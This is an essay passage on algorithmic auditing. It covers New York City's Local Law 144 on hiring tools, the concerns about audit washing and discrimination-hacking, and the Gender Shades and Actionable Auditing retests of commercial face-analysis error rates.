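Critics use the term "audit washing" for an audit that makes a product look sound without testing it properly. Gerchick and colleagues cite this concern and a related one, "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or models that give the most favourable figures. New York City's law leaves room for both. People can also read too much into the narrow calculation it requires. When the law took effect, some news outlets reported that it made companies prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, although a tool can have any impact ratio and still comply.

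The best-known evidence that publication can improve products comes from face analysis. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested products from the three companies that *Gender Shades* had named in 2018. All three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++, from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM and from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

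The comparison suggests that public criticism sped up the improvement, but it can't show by how much. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so nobody knows whether those two companies had been improving too. The retest also used the same set of faces as the original audit, so a company could have prepared for it.

Companies in hiring and lending have made real but limited changes. After ORCAA's interviews, HireVue changed how it handled very short answers. Upstart adopted nearly all of its monitor's recommendations except the one on choosing a less discriminatory model. Both companies kept control over the most expensive decisions.

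Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers responded to the law by giving up the tools, even without enforcement. This helped applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the tools produced smaller gaps, and no law requires an audit of the recruiters.

"Gender Shades" chose the companies, ran the same test on each and published the results whether or not the companies liked them. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether the law applies, hires the auditor and posts the result on its own website, with little risk of a fine if it posts nothing. The charge of audit washing is therefore much more persuasive against audits that the employer controls in this way than against audits in general. Whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination is unknown, because nobody has comparable figures for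 the employers that posted no results.
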